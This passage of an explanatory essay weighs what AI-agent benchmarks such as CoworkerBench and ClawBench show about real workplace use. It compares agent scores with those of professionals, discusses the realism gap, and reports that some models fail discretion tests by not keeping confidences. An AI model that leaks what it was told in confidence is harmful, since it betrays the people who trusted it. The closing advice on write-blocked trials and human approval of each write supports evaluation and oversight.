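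Low scores also don't mean a person would do better. Barres and colleagues had professionals work through some of the same simulated days, and those without an AI assistant fully passed only 6.2% of them. The comparison is unfair to the professionals, who were new to the company and worked against a clock running eight times faster than normal. Still, the average agent beat the professionals, with and without assistants, by 26 percentage points on technical requirements. On discretion and fairness, agents and professionals scored about the same.

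Other features of the tests make the scores too optimistic. Simulated colleagues may be more patient than real ones, and copied websites are tidier than live ones. ClawBench, made by ZJU-REAL, sends agents to real sites to book travel, order food and apply for jobs. ZJU-REAL's *Can AI Agents Complete Everyday Online Tasks?* reports a top score of 33.3%. Neurohive's *ClawBench* contrasts this with scores of 65% to 75% on older benchmarks that use copies of websites. Live sites may explain part of the gap, but the tasks also differ, so we can't tell how much. The best agent in that comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also no longer among the strongest.

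*RealClawBench* (2026) uses the term "realism gap" for what benchmarks lose when they leave out users' unstated intentions and the existing state of their files. To try to close the gap, it rebuilds tasks from real sessions with the agent OpenClaw, which makes the requests more representative, at least of the developers who use OpenClaw.

Rankings may carry over better than percentages, but only for some qualities. Across nine models, scores on CoworkerBench closely followed a general index of AI capability, with a correlation of 0.93 (1 is a perfect match). The index was a poor guide to which models kept confidences, with a correlation of 0.30 across 15 models. The second result rests on 36 requirements, and Barres and colleagues noticed it only after comparing many kinds of requirement, though it remained statistically significant when they allowed for the number of comparisons. A buyer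 can reasonably use general benchmarks to draw up a shortlist, but would need to test discretion separately.

The best model may also depend on the kind of work. In *EverydayBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first overall, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were best at producing customised documents and other deliverables. Only 13 tasks were of that type, so a few more could easily change the order.

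All this evidence compares benchmarks with each other. Neither ShellBench nor CoworkerBench compares an agent's score with what happened to people who used it at work. Replit decided to choose models with ViBench, which shows that one company finds such a test useful, but not that a higher score leads to more satisfied customers.

A company can get more direct evidence from its own records. It can give the agent past requests for which it knows the right outcome, block every write action, and compare what the agent would have done with what should have happened. The trial should include days when a customer changed an order halfway through, a booking system failed or a manager called the job off. With writes blocked, the agent never sees the consequences of its actions, so the next step is live work in which a person approves or refuses each write. The approvals and refusals show which tasks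 the agent can do without asking.
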